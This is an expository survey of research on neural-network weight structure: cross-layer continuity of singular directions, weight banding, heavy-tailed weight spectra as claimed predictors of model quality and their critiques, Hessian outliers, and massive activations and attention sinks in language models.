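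The final weights are the initial weights plus all the updates, so continuity also requires the updates to outgrow the random initial weights. Jeong and colleagues tested this by switching off Adam's adaptive scaling, which made the updates small. Continuity fell to 0.05, which is chance level, but accuracy was still 96.8%. When they then shrank the initial weights, continuity rose to 0.96 at the smallest scale, while accuracy fell to 88.5%. Evidently, a network can do well on this task without geometric continuity, and high continuity can accompany lower accuracy.

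### Why the activation matters

Without an activation, each layer multiplies h by T = I + W, where I is the identity matrix. Two layers in a row compute T₂T₁h. Now choose any rotation R, replace T₁ with RT₁, and replace T₂ with T₂Rᵀ. Because RᵀR = I, the result is the same:

(T₂Rᵀ)(RT₁) = T₂T₁

The two weight matrices have changed, and their singular vectors may now point in different directions, but the network computes the same function. The loss is flat along all such changes, so it doesn't prevent them. The gradient has no component in a flat direction, but Adam's steps can have one because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. Over many steps, this can make the layers drift apart.

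ReLU removes this freedom. Rotating (1, −1) by 90° gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0, 1). Since the order matters, inserting a rotation between two layers changes the network's output, and the loss penalizes that change.

If this explanation is right, a nonlinear activation that is rotation-equivariant should not produce high continuity. Rotation-equivariant means that rotating the activation's input gives the same result as rotating its output. Testing such an activation is important because removing ReLU removes both the nonlinearity and the fixed axes.

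The first version of the paper used the activation x·tanh(‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The vectors in the network had lengths of roughly 5 to 41, and tanh(5) is already 0.9999, so the activation multiplied everything by almost exactly 1. The team had in effect trained the linear network twice. Continuity was therefore about as low as without any activation, which had looked like a clear confirmation. The team reported the problem in the revision.

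The replacement divides each vector by its length, keeping only its direction. It is rotation-equivariant and, by the team's measure, about as nonlinear as a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1. Continuity reached 0.91 with the leaky ReLU but only 0.44 with the replacement, so nonlinearity alone is not enough to produce high continuity. Fixed axes alone are not enough either. Reordering the coordinates after each layer breaks the rotational symmetry but keeps the network linear, and continuity stayed at 0.14.

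The new control is less decisive than the old one seemed to be. If drift were causing the low continuity, the summed gradients should agree across layers and the weights should not, as in the linear network. But the summed gradients had a continuity of only 0.48, and the weights' continuity was nearly as high. The experiment supports the claim that fixed axes matter, but it doesn't show that drift lowers continuity in this nonlinear network.

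Changing the activation gradually gives better support. A leaky ReLU is linear at slope 1 and an ordinary ReLU at slope 0. As the slope fell from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, continuity rose from 0.19 to 0.53, 0.81, 0.91 and 0.96. Accuracy rose only from 96.5% to 97.6%, so better performance is unlikely to be the cause. A tanh network with 97.0% accuracy had a continuity of 0.85, more than four times that of the leaky ReLU with slope 0.7.

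For an activation σ, Jeong and colleagues measure how far it is from being rotation-equivariant by averaging over random rotations R and the vectors z that occur in the trained network:

error = E‖σ(Rz) − Rσ(z)‖² / E‖σ(z)‖²

Across 12 nonlinear networks with residual connections and no normalisation, the rank correlation between this error and continuity was 0.89. The error predicts continuity well but not completely. The absolute value function has a larger error than tanh (2.0 against 0.6), yet it gave a continuity of only 0.50.

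### Watching continuity form and collapse

Ordinary initial weights make it hard to tell whether a linear network never develops continuity or develops it and then loses it. Jeong and colleagues therefore started from tiny weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so that the first updates immediately outweighed them. After one epoch, the linear network had a continuity of 0.99. By epoch 15, continuity had fallen to about 0.19, and the leading directions had turned by 83° to 90° since the first epoch. In the ReLU network, they turned by only 15° to 31° and turned together, so continuity stayed near 0.95.

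The weights lost their continuity between epochs 5 and 13, before the gradients lost theirs at epoch 15. Accuracy in the linear network dropped from 92% to 61% at that point. It soon recovered to 92%, but continuity did not return.

To test whether drift caused the collapse, the team removed the part of every update that pointed along the flat directions. The removed part was 38% of the update's length in the first epoch and up to 86% later. Continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 during the period when it had fallen to 0.16 in the untouched network, and accuracy did not drop suddenly. In another run, the team stopped removing the drift at epoch 25, and continuity collapsed by epoch 43.

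I consider this the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the intervention blocks the proposed mechanism without changing the architecture. However, each of these runs used a single seed. Continuity also still declined slowly, to 0.53 by epoch 50, and the team has not identified why. The drift experiments used only Adam. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the linear network also had low continuity, but the updates had not grown larger than the initial weights, so those runs don't test the drift explanation.

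The team also rotated the weights of trained networks. In the linear network, they could remove continuity without losing accuracy by compensating for the rotations. No such compensation exists in the ReLU network, and its accuracy fell along with continuity. Fully random rotations of each weight matrix preserved all its singular values but reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 10%, which is chance level. One therefore cannot tell a working network from a ruined one from singular values alone. The result does not prove that the network needs continuity, because random rotations also scramble everything else the layers have learned.

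### From digits to transformers

To test whether the explanation also holds for transformers, Jeong and colleagues trained an 8-layer Llama-style model with about 34 million weights on Wikipedia text. When they removed the activation from the feed-forward block, Gate's continuity fell from 0.66 to 0.37, while perplexity rose only slightly, from 41.9 to 43.2.

Gate's continuity fell as predicted, but at 0.37 it is still well above the chance level of 0.05. The model has other nonlinear steps, including the multiplication of Gate's result by Up's. Up's continuity rose from 0.23 to 0.36. Without the activation, Gate and Up have interchangeable roles in the formula, so it makes sense that their continuity ended up almost equal.

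The team trained each of these variants with only one seed. GELU and SiLU have very similar shapes, so the difference between Gate's continuity with GELU (0.80) and with SiLU (0.66) gives some idea of the uncertainty. The drop after removing SiLU is about twice that difference. The team also trained a model without residual connections, but it hardly learned anything (its perplexity was 1,700), so we can conclude little from its low continuity.

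The team attributes V's low continuity to V having no activation of its own. To test this, they added SiLU to V's output, this time with three seeds. V's continuity rose from 0.20 to 0.33 in input space and from 0.04 to 0.47 in output space, with no clear change in perplexity. An activation on V does create continuity, but most of the increase is on the side that does not face the residual stream, which the general rule about stream-facing sides would not have predicted.

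The evidence for Q and K is indirect. Jeong and colleagues credit softmax with fixing the axes of Q and K, but acknowledge that they cannot remove it without changing the attention mechanism itself. Softmax acts on dot products between queries and keys, and applying the same rotation to both leaves every dot product unchanged. Softmax therefore doesn't fix individual coordinates in the way ReLU does, and the high continuity of Q and K may need another explanation.

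The pattern is common but not universal. Four of five further language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, resembled Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, in which the output directions of O and Down were scattered. In a separate comparison, OLMo-2 1B had higher continuity for V (0.53) than for Q (0.42), although its V has no activation either. Qwen2.5-1.5B had unusually low values for Q and K, and the team does not know why. Nobody has yet tracked how the layers of a large model drift during training.

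Of the five stages of understanding, researchers have reached control by intervention for geometric continuity in small networks. They have also partly derived it for the linear case. In large language models, they have described it well and reproduced it, but they infer its cause mostly from the small networks.

### Shared parameters and layer pruning

If layers have directions in common, it should be possible to store those directions once. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) gives the storage cost of Basis Sharing. Suppose m layers each have a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, and we approximate each one with r singular directions. Storing them separately takes mr(d_out + d_in) numbers. Sharing the output-side basis takes

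r·d_out + m·r·d_in

For two 4096 × 4096 matrices and r = 1,000, this reduces storage by 25%, from 16.4 million numbers to 12.3 million. It does not reduce computation, because each layer must still apply the shared basis separately.

The continuity measurements suggest sharing the input side for Q, K, Gate and Up, and the output side for O and Down. But they describe only one direction per matrix, and compression needs hundreds. In the ReLU network for digits, the second singular vectors had a continuity of 0.20, compared with 0.96 for the first.

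In a first test, Jeong and colleagues replaced each pair of neighbouring matrices with their average, without retraining. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.9% for ReLU, from 96.3% to 77.1% for tanh, and from 96.4% to 66.0% for the leaky ReLU with slope 0.7. The order of these drops matches the order of the networks' continuity, but the test covered only three networks, with one seed each.

Continuity is even less certain to help with layer pruning, which removes whole layers to make a model smaller, because two layers can read from the same direction and use what they read differently. Jeong and colleagues leave open whether continuity can help with either method.

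### Weight banding, an earlier case

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (*Weight Banding*, 2021) traced a different pattern to its cause with fewer experiments. They plotted the weights in the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image.) The filters had horizontal stripes, unlike those in any other layer, and the pattern was so striking that the team first took it for a bug.

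A simplified network trained on images rotated by 90° developed vertical stripes instead of horizontal ones. Stripes caused by a numerical error in the software would not have rotated with the images, so they had to depend on something in the photographs that makes vertical position informative.

Many image classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions and so discards its location. AlexNet, an older classifier without this step, had no stripes. When the team removed the pooling from their simplified network, its stripes disappeared. They suggested that the network uses the stripes to preserve information about vertical position that pooling would discard.

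That interpretation is less certain than the causal link. To the team's surprise, when they averaged only along each row, which keeps vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared clearly in the layer before it. They also repeated the two main interventions in three standard classifiers, training each from scratch. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three, while removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19.

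The banding experiments provide less detail than the work on geometric continuity about how training produces the pattern step by step. But Petrov and colleagues tested their proposed cause by retraining standard, full-size networks, which nobody has done for continuity in large language models. They made no practical recommendation and were unsure whether banding helps or harms a network.

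## Testing whether heavy-tailed weight spectra predict model quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who studied the spectra of trained weight matrices, argued that the exponent α indicates how well training has gone. If they are right, anyone can judge how well an open model was trained from its weights, without training data or a test set. Metrics based on the spectrum correlate with accuracy in some groups of models, but the correlation can fail in others. It is also possible that α tends to accompany good training but is not a reliable measure of it.

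### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. Researchers usually compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the eigenvalues of a large matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. They all lie between two sharp edges:

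λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)², where q = M/N

Between the edges, the density is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ)

For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns and σ² = 1, the edges are at 0.25 and 2.25. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge by an amount of order M^(−2/3). An eigenvalue well above this range is a spike, and independent entries of ordinary size cannot explain it.

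Most networks start training with weights of this kind, so the Marchenko–Pastur law is the natural null model for a spectrum. Training often adds a few spikes or a long tail. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) point out in *SETOL* that the individual weights have no such tail, so it must come from correlations between them. Shuffling the entries of the matrix should therefore restore the Marchenko–Pastur law. Martin (2026) uses this shuffle as a diagnostic in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*. He calls any eigenvalue that still lies beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge after shuffling a correlation trap, and takes it as a sign of overfitting.

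### Fitting α

A power law describes the tail if the density is proportional to λ^(−α) above some cut-off λ_min. With α = 2, the density falls to a quarter each time λ doubles, and with α = 4 it falls to a sixteenth. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

where the sum runs over the n eigenvalues at or above the cut-off.

Suppose a layer has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With the cut-off at 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77, which add up to 6.93, so α = 1 + 5/6.93 = 1.72. With the cut-off at 4, only 4, 8 and 16 remain. After each is divided by the cut-off, their logarithms add up to 2.08, so α = 1 + 3/2.08 = 2.44. By Martin and Mahoney's criteria, the first value indicates an overfitted layer and the second a good one.

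Five eigenvalues are too few. The standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is still 0.42 for 50 eigenvalues and α = 4, and this holds only if the cut-off is correct. The usual procedure is to try every possible cut-off and keep the one that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions). This does not always clearly single out one cut-off. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of VGG19, an image classifier, in which two very different cut-offs have almost the same distance, and they regard only one of the fits as good.

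The tail may also not be a power law. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) compared how well several distributions fit 345 layers from five pretrained models. A log-normal distribution fitted significantly better than a power law in 20 layers, a power law fitted significantly better in none, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other 325. α can still summarise how quickly the tail falls, but a fitted value is not evidence that the tail follows a power law.

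### Martin and Mahoney's theory

Regularisation is anything that discourages a network from overfitting. Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation because they believe that training does this by itself, by building correlations into the weights. They sort layers by their spectra:

| Fitted α | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No good power-law fit | Close to random, perhaps with spikes |
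| Above 6 | Weak tail, undertrained |
| 2 to 6 | Well trained |
| Below 2 | Overfitted |

According to Martin and Hinrichs, 80% to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained models fall between 2 and 6.

The boundaries come from an analogy with matrices whose entries are independent and themselves heavy-tailed. If the density of the entries falls as r^(−(μ+1)), the spectrum of an infinitely large matrix has α = μ/2 + 1. The middle class, with μ between 2 and 4, should then have α between 2 and 3. But the fitted α is often higher in finite matrices, so Martin and Mahoney extend the range to 6. The upper limit therefore depends partly on the size and shape of the matrices.

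In his November 2026 paper, Martin puts more weight on the lower limit and treats α ≈ 2 as the optimum. One of his arguments is easy to check. The eigenvalues between Λ and bΛ contribute an amount proportional to

∫ λ · λ^(−α) dλ, from Λ to bΛ

to the sum of all eigenvalues. At α = 2 this is ln b wherever the band lies, so every scale contributes equally. Above 2 the small eigenvalues of the tail contribute most, and below 2 the largest do. Martin links dominance by a few large eigenvalues to overfitting, and in one small network α did fall below 2 after a late collapse that followed grokking. The calculation itself is sound, but it says nothing about test accuracy. That connection rests on observations of trained models.

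### The 2021 evidence and a later check

In the best-known study, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) found that several spectral metrics ranked image classifiers of the same family by accuracy. One of these metrics was α̂ = α log λ_max, which combines the shape of the tail with its size.

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) recomputed the metrics on the 2021 weights and on current ones. Mahoney is also a co-author of this paper. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with accuracy. Lower scores are meant to indicate better models, so a useful metric should have a strongly negative correlation.

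| Image classifiers | α̂ | α |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 2021 weights | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet, 2021 weights | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| VGG, 2021 weights | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| These three families together | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| ResNet, current weights | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Current models without dropout, except vision transformers | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Current models with dropout | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Current vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.77 |

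(Dropout switches off random units during training. Here it refers to models that use it just before the final layer.)

On the 2021 weights, α̂ did very well, but α alone did not. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Torchvision, the library that supplies these models, has only four DenseNets, and a random metric has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models correctly. Deeper models in a family are also usually more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank them well.

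The ResNets are the most informative case because only their training changed. With current weights, α̂ no longer ranks them perfectly. Wilson and colleagues suggest that modern training may have over-regularised the weights. Whatever the reason, a correlation that disappears when the training method changes is not a safe basis for judging an unfamiliar model.

### Where the tails come from

Even if α predicts little, the heavy tails still need an explanation. Kothapalli and colleagues showed that large optimiser steps can produce them without any randomness from small batches. A step creates a spike in the spectrum, and later steps spread it into a tail.

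Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, explains how the spike arises. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in a direction set by the gradient's sign. If a single pair of directions dominates the gradient, the update to a layer with h rows and d columns has only one nonzero singular value, η√(hd). Liu divides WᵀW by d, so this adds an eigenvalue of about η²h. For h = 750, d = 500 and η = 0.1, that is 7.5, well beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge at 4.95. At a more usual learning rate of 0.001, the step would add only 0.00075.

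The spike then has to spread. Liu proves that Adam alone does not guarantee this, because if the gradients keep pointing in the same pair of directions, so do the updates. In 330 runs on small networks with artificial data, the number of steps before a heavy tail appeared roughly followed

τ ≈ C · Δ^(−0.63) · d^(0.77)

where Δ is the distance of the first spike from the edge. Doubling Δ shortens the wait by about 35%, and doubling the width d lengthens it by about 71%. The fit explains 68% of the variation (R² = 0.683) among runs that developed a tail. Plain gradient descent never met Liu's criterion for a heavy tail under the settings tested, so the choice of optimiser matters. Nor did test error fall steadily as the tails grew heavier.

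Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed a statistical description in 2025, the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution. It covers the whole spectrum, including the bulk, and produces heavy tails without heavy-tailed entries. One of its parameters, κ, controls how far the spectrum departs from the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. From the formulas that Wilson and colleagues give for the mean and the second moment, the variance of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is

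γ(1 + 2/κ)

where γ is the ratio of columns to rows. For γ = 0.5, this is 1.5 at κ = 1 and 0.6 at κ = 10, and it approaches the Marchenko–Pastur value of 0.5 as κ grows. The distribution closely fits the final layers of ResNet50 and Pythia-12B, although Wilson and colleagues removed the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues from some matrices before fitting. Far out in the tail its density falls exponentially, so it is not a true power law.

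In their theory, SETOL, Martin and Hinrichs take the spectrum of a trained layer as given and try to explain why it should matter for accuracy. They treat the trained layer as a teacher and use methods from statistical physics to estimate how well random student layers can match it. The network's accuracy is then approximately a product of layer qualities, each depending only on that layer's spectrum. The derivation also gives a second condition for an ideal layer, that the suitably normalised eigenvalues in its tail multiply to one, as 4, 1 and 0.25 do. In a three-layer network and several large models, this condition tended to hold where α was near 2.

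Two conditions that agree are better evidence than one. But the spectrum alone cannot determine a layer's quality in general, because the random rotations that ruined Jeong and colleagues' digit classifier left every singular value, and therefore α, unchanged. SETOL can therefore apply only to matrices that training has produced, and it does not explain how training produces them.

### A metric derived from the final layer

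Wilson and colleagues wanted a metric with a statistical justification. They divide a network into its features Φ (the values that enter the final layer) and the final weight matrix W, so the outputs are ΦW. They ask how probable the training labels would be if the final weights were random. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, and a low value means the features suit the task.

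Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove the data from the formula by making some strong assumptions:

- The network minimises squared error, and the random final weights follow a normal distribution.
- It reproduces its training labels exactly.
- Its final weights are the smallest that do so.
- It has more features than outputs, and at least as many training examples as outputs.

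Under these assumptions W carries the necessary information about features and labels. The remaining terms are the same for all models trained on the same data, which leaves

F(W) = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

Here m is the number of outputs, and λ sets how strongly the normal distribution favours small weights. Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the eigenvalues, and log det(WᵀW) is the sum of their logarithms. Large eigenvalues raise F through the first term, and very small ones raise it through the second.

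The value of λ that minimises F is m/Tr(WᵀW). Substituting it gives

F = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean)

The matrix used earlier to introduce singular values had eigenvalues 45 and 5. Their arithmetic mean is 25 and their geometric mean is 15, so the second term is ½ log(25/15) ≈ 0.26. If both eigenvalues were 25, the term would be zero. The metric therefore favours even spectra, which is surprising in a paper meant to explain why heavy tails predict quality.

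The main theorem has the same implication. An HTMP spectrum whose smallest eigenvalue is close to zero has a best ratio of κ to the scale parameter β. Once a network has reached this ratio, F falls as κ rises and the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. Wilson and colleagues note that the spectrum of trained weights cannot fully reach that law, because random weights generally do not fit a complex training set. The derivation gives a reason to expect that the shape of the spectrum contains information about model quality, but it does not imply that a heavier tail is better.

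### Tests of the free energy

Among current image classifiers other than vision transformers, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71 for models without dropout. This was much better than the correlation for α̂ or α on the same models, though within the ResNeXt family it was +0.50. The correlation was 0.00 for models with dropout before the final layer and 0.14 for vision transformers. Wilson and colleagues excluded these two groups from their main result and suggested possible reasons for the failures, but have not tested those explanations.

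They also tested two families of open language models. Across six Pythia models, the correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was −0.66. Across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion weights, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, was −0.77. With only six models, correlations at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. Larger models in a family also tend to be better, so the number of weights might predict accuracy just as well. Language models also do not meet the assumptions of the derivation, since they do not reproduce their training text exactly.

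Wilson and colleagues found much stronger correlations during training, but these depended on how they chose λ. They trained ResNet50 on two collections of small images. When they took λ from the epoch with the lowest test error, the correlation between free energy and test loss was 0.93 on one collection and 0.98 on the other. When they instead computed λ from the weights at each epoch, the correlation was very poor.

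This choice also weakens Wilson and colleagues' finding that test error is lowest when the spectrum reaches its predicted optimum. Their formulas place the optimum where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ, and they set λ to one divided by the mean eigenvalue at the best epoch, so the optimum and the best epoch coincide by construction. They acknowledge that they tuned λ afterwards and leave predicting it in advance to future work.

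The Pythia results are cleaner evidence. The choice of λ makes little difference, and the correlations during training were 0.99 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.97 for the 12-billion-weight model. But a language model's loss falls through most of training, so any other quantity that changes steadily over the same period would also correlate strongly with it.

### Changing the spectrum but not the function

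Mason-Williams and colleagues attacked the problem from the other side in November 2026. If a metric measures the quality of a network, two networks that compute the same function should get nearly the same score. They first considered a network with two layers:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Multiplying W₁ by a positive number b and dividing W₂ by b does not change the output, because ReLU(bz) = b·ReLU(z). But it multiplies every eigenvalue of the first layer by b² and divides every eigenvalue of the second by b². Norms, α̂ and several other metrics can therefore take almost any value for the same function, and averaging over layers does not prevent this.

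The exponent α passes this test because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. However, each ReLU neuron can be rescaled by its own factor, which can change those ratios. For example, a first layer W₁ with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 1 and 1. Multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the weights that leave this neuron by 10 keeps the function the same but changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1, so α can change as well. Liu makes a similar point about networks without nonlinear steps. If two layers compute BA, then (BS⁻¹)(SA) is the same map for any invertible matrix S, and S can give SA almost any spectrum.

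These arguments rule out a metric that works for every possible set of weights. A metric that fails under arbitrary rescaling could still be useful for networks trained in similar ways, because training is more likely to produce some equivalent sets of weights than others. Weight decay, for example, penalises a network with huge weights in one layer and tiny weights in another more than an equivalent network with balanced layers.

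### Replacing layers with random weights

In their main experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues took pretrained networks and replaced one layer at a time with new random weights. They then measured the accuracy of the whole network and the α of the random layer. For each type of layer, the table gives the averages and the share of random layers whose α was between 2 and 6.

| Replaced layer | Original accuracy | Accuracy afterwards | α of random layer | Share in range |
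|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Q, K and V | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, Q, K and V | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Pythia-1B, Q, K and V | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 | 0% |
| ResNet34, downsampling | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 | 43% |

In GPT-2 Large, a random attention layer hardly affected next-token accuracy, although its α was far outside the range. In ResNet34, the downsampling layers often had α values within the range, yet replacing one of these layers ruined the network. Residual connections probably explain much of the robustness, since information can bypass a bad block.

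Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small digit classifier without residual connections. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and the average α was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. When they reset one of the three middle layers (FC3 to FC5) to its own initial weights, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. When they instead gave that layer fresh random weights from the same distribution, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. α had similar distributions after both kinds of replacement. The rest of the network had adapted to the layer's particular initial weights, and the spectrum contains no information about that adaptation.

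Untrained layers can also have an α in the good range, between 2 and 6. Of 10,000 random 512 × 512 matrices, 16.6% did. The share was about 6% for an untrained convolutional layer of ResNet34 and about 8% for an untrained output layer in a vision transformer's attention block. These chance results are a serious problem for judging a single layer, but less so for a whole network. The digit classifier has four 512 × 512 layers, and if they were independent, all four would fall in the range by chance in only about one in 1,300 networks.

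### Training with α held fixed

A good test of whether the range matters is to prevent α from changing during training. Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, froze the singular values in Σ, and trained only the singular vectors in U and V. They trained ten networks in each of three α ranges (2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20) and found no significant differences in accuracy between the ranges. The networks in the highest range classified 90.2% of the digits correctly. All three groups did worse than ordinarily trained networks, which the team attributes to the frozen singular values.

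In a related experiment, they set every singular value to 1 at the start and trained different parts of the matrices:

| What training could change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% |
| Singular vectors only | 95.5% |
| Both | 97.5% |

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that most of the learning happens in the singular vectors, and the first row strongly supports this. Training the singular values as well reduces the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, so they also contribute. The α of the fully trained networks averaged 34, far above the supposed limit.

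The starting weights also influence the final α. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the initial spectrum, networks that started with an α above 6 learned the task, and their α fell towards the usual range of 2 to 6, though some finished outside it. Networks that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn. The researchers therefore attribute the usual values partly to standard initialisation and partly to stochastic gradient descent. They think good networks fall in this range because engineers train nearly all networks in similar ways.

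### Is the correlation enough?

Defenders of the theory can object that Martin and Mahoney described networks trained in the ordinary way, and that no training run would produce a network with a random layer inserted. The inserted layer is untrained, so a high α is the correct diagnosis. On this view, α must correlate reliably with performance among ordinary models but need not cause it.

I think this objection succeeds against the layer replacements, which show that α does not measure how much a layer contributes to accuracy but do not test how well α ranks finished models. It is less successful against the experiments that changed the initial spectrum, because those networks did go through ordinary training. It fails against the results for current image classifiers, which are exactly the models the theory is meant to cover. The better classifiers tended to have a higher α, the opposite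 of what one would expect from the theory.

In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (April 2026) replaced the normalisation step of GPT-2-style models with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), a function that squeezes large values into a fixed range. In models with 3.78 billion weights, DyT lowered the mean α from 5.44 to 4.04 and raised the share of layers in the power-law range from 63% to 92%. Both changes are clear improvements by the theory's criteria, but DyT also raised the loss on held-out text by 27.9%.

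The increase in loss is based on three seeds and is not quite significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.078). The models also saw only 118 million tokens, far too few for their size, so neither version was well trained. But the mismatch also appears in other cases. DyT lowered α in nine of the ten combinations of model size and data that Verma checked. It reduced the loss in only five of all the combinations in the study, so in at least four of those nine, α improved while the loss got worse. Verma attributes this to DyT imposing structure on the weights directly, whereas in ordinary training the structure comes from learning.

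It is unclear whether Martin or Mahoney has replied to Mason-Williams and colleagues. In a paper published a month before that challenge, Mahoney and Wilson conceded that α was a poor predictor in their own comparisons and recommended a different metric.

### Pruning and layer-wise tuning

Engineers already use α to treat layers differently. AlphaPruning, which Mahoney helped to develop, uses it to set the share of weights removed from each layer of a language model. Other methods use it to set a separate learning rate or weight decay for each layer, to select where to add trainable parts for fine-tuning, or to determine when to stop training. Martin has proposed an optimiser extension based on the same theory.

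Such a method can work even if α does not measure quality. Layers differ in type, shape and depth, and α may happen to separate those that tolerate pruning from those that do not. A fair test would keep the same set of pruning ratios but assign them to the layers at random, or by a simple rule based on depth. If assigning them by α worked better, α would be useful for pruning, whatever its relation to accuracy.

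When some data are available, researchers can assess a network more directly by measuring its neurons' activity. In the digit classifier, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often neurons in an altered layer were active when the original neurons were inactive, or the reverse. The rank correlation between this mismatch rate and accuracy was −0.78, compared with −0.05 for α. They recommend metrics that use both weights and data until someone finds a weight-only metric that passes their tests.

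### Outliers in the curvature of the loss

Researchers have had more success with the spectrum of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. In trained classifiers, most of its eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few are much larger than the rest. Sagun and colleagues noticed in 2017 that the number of these outliers roughly matches the number of classes. In 2019, Papyan traced the outliers to the averages of certain gradients within each class.

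The reason is mostly linear algebra. The main part of the Hessian is an average of terms ggᵀ, where each g is a vector of gradients belonging to one example. Split every g into the mean of its class, μ_c, and a remainder. The class means contribute

Σ p_c μ_c μ_cᵀ, summed over the classes c

where p_c is the weight of each class. With C classes, this matrix has at most C nonzero eigenvalues. They are large because examples of the same class push the weights in similar directions. The remainders point in many different directions and form the bulk.

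This explanation predicts the number of outliers before anyone measures it, about 10 for a network that recognises digits and about 100 for one that distinguishes 100 kinds of object. It also implies that subtracting the class means should remove the outliers. No comparable prediction exists yet for weight spectra. Wilson and colleagues still have to fit κ and β to each trained matrix. They leave it to future work to derive these values from the network and its training.

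## Separating outlier dimensions from attention sinks

In most large language models, the first token carries massive activations and is also an attention sink. These patterns could occur together because one causes the other, or because the same design choice happens to favour both. Researchers have trained models that show each pattern without the other. In a finished model that has both, however, the massive activations contribute to the sink.

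### How researchers found the patterns

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues reported outlier dimensions in BERT, an early transformer that analyses text but does not generate it. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Timkey and van Schijndel found similar coordinates in GPT-2, also in 2021. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues connected the outliers to failures of large models running on 8-bit numbers.

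An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. The simplest quantization scheme sets the step size to the largest absolute value divided by 127, then rounds every number to a whole number of steps. For the vector (60, 1.1, −0.3, 0.2), the step is 60/127 ≈ 0.47 and the result is (60, 0.94, −0.47, 0). The 0.2 has become 0, and the −0.3 has grown in magnitude by more than 50%. Without the 60, the step would be 0.009, and 0.2 would become 0.199.

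The transformer's architecture doesn't obviously explain why the large values sit in single coordinates, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it leaves the computed function almost unchanged. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) recounts that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and attributed the preferred coordinates to Adam's separate rescaling of each coordinate. *S2D* (2026) cites findings that plain gradient descent produces far fewer outliers than Adam, and that rotating the axes in which Adam works removes the outliers without harming performance.

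Adam may explain why large values line up with coordinates, but not why the largest ones appear at the first token. That pattern became clear in 2024. Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks and found that a model can keep processing text far beyond its training length if it keeps the sink tokens in memory. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (a different team from Sun and colleagues, 2026) described massive activations, which they defined as values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median size in their vector. Yu and colleagues reported "super weights", single weights that can induce massive activations and whose removal can damage the whole model.

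### How massive activations form

Sun and colleagues followed massive activations through the 64 blocks of Llama 2 7B. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values persist because blocks 5 to 61 add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates. Block 62 then cancels them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

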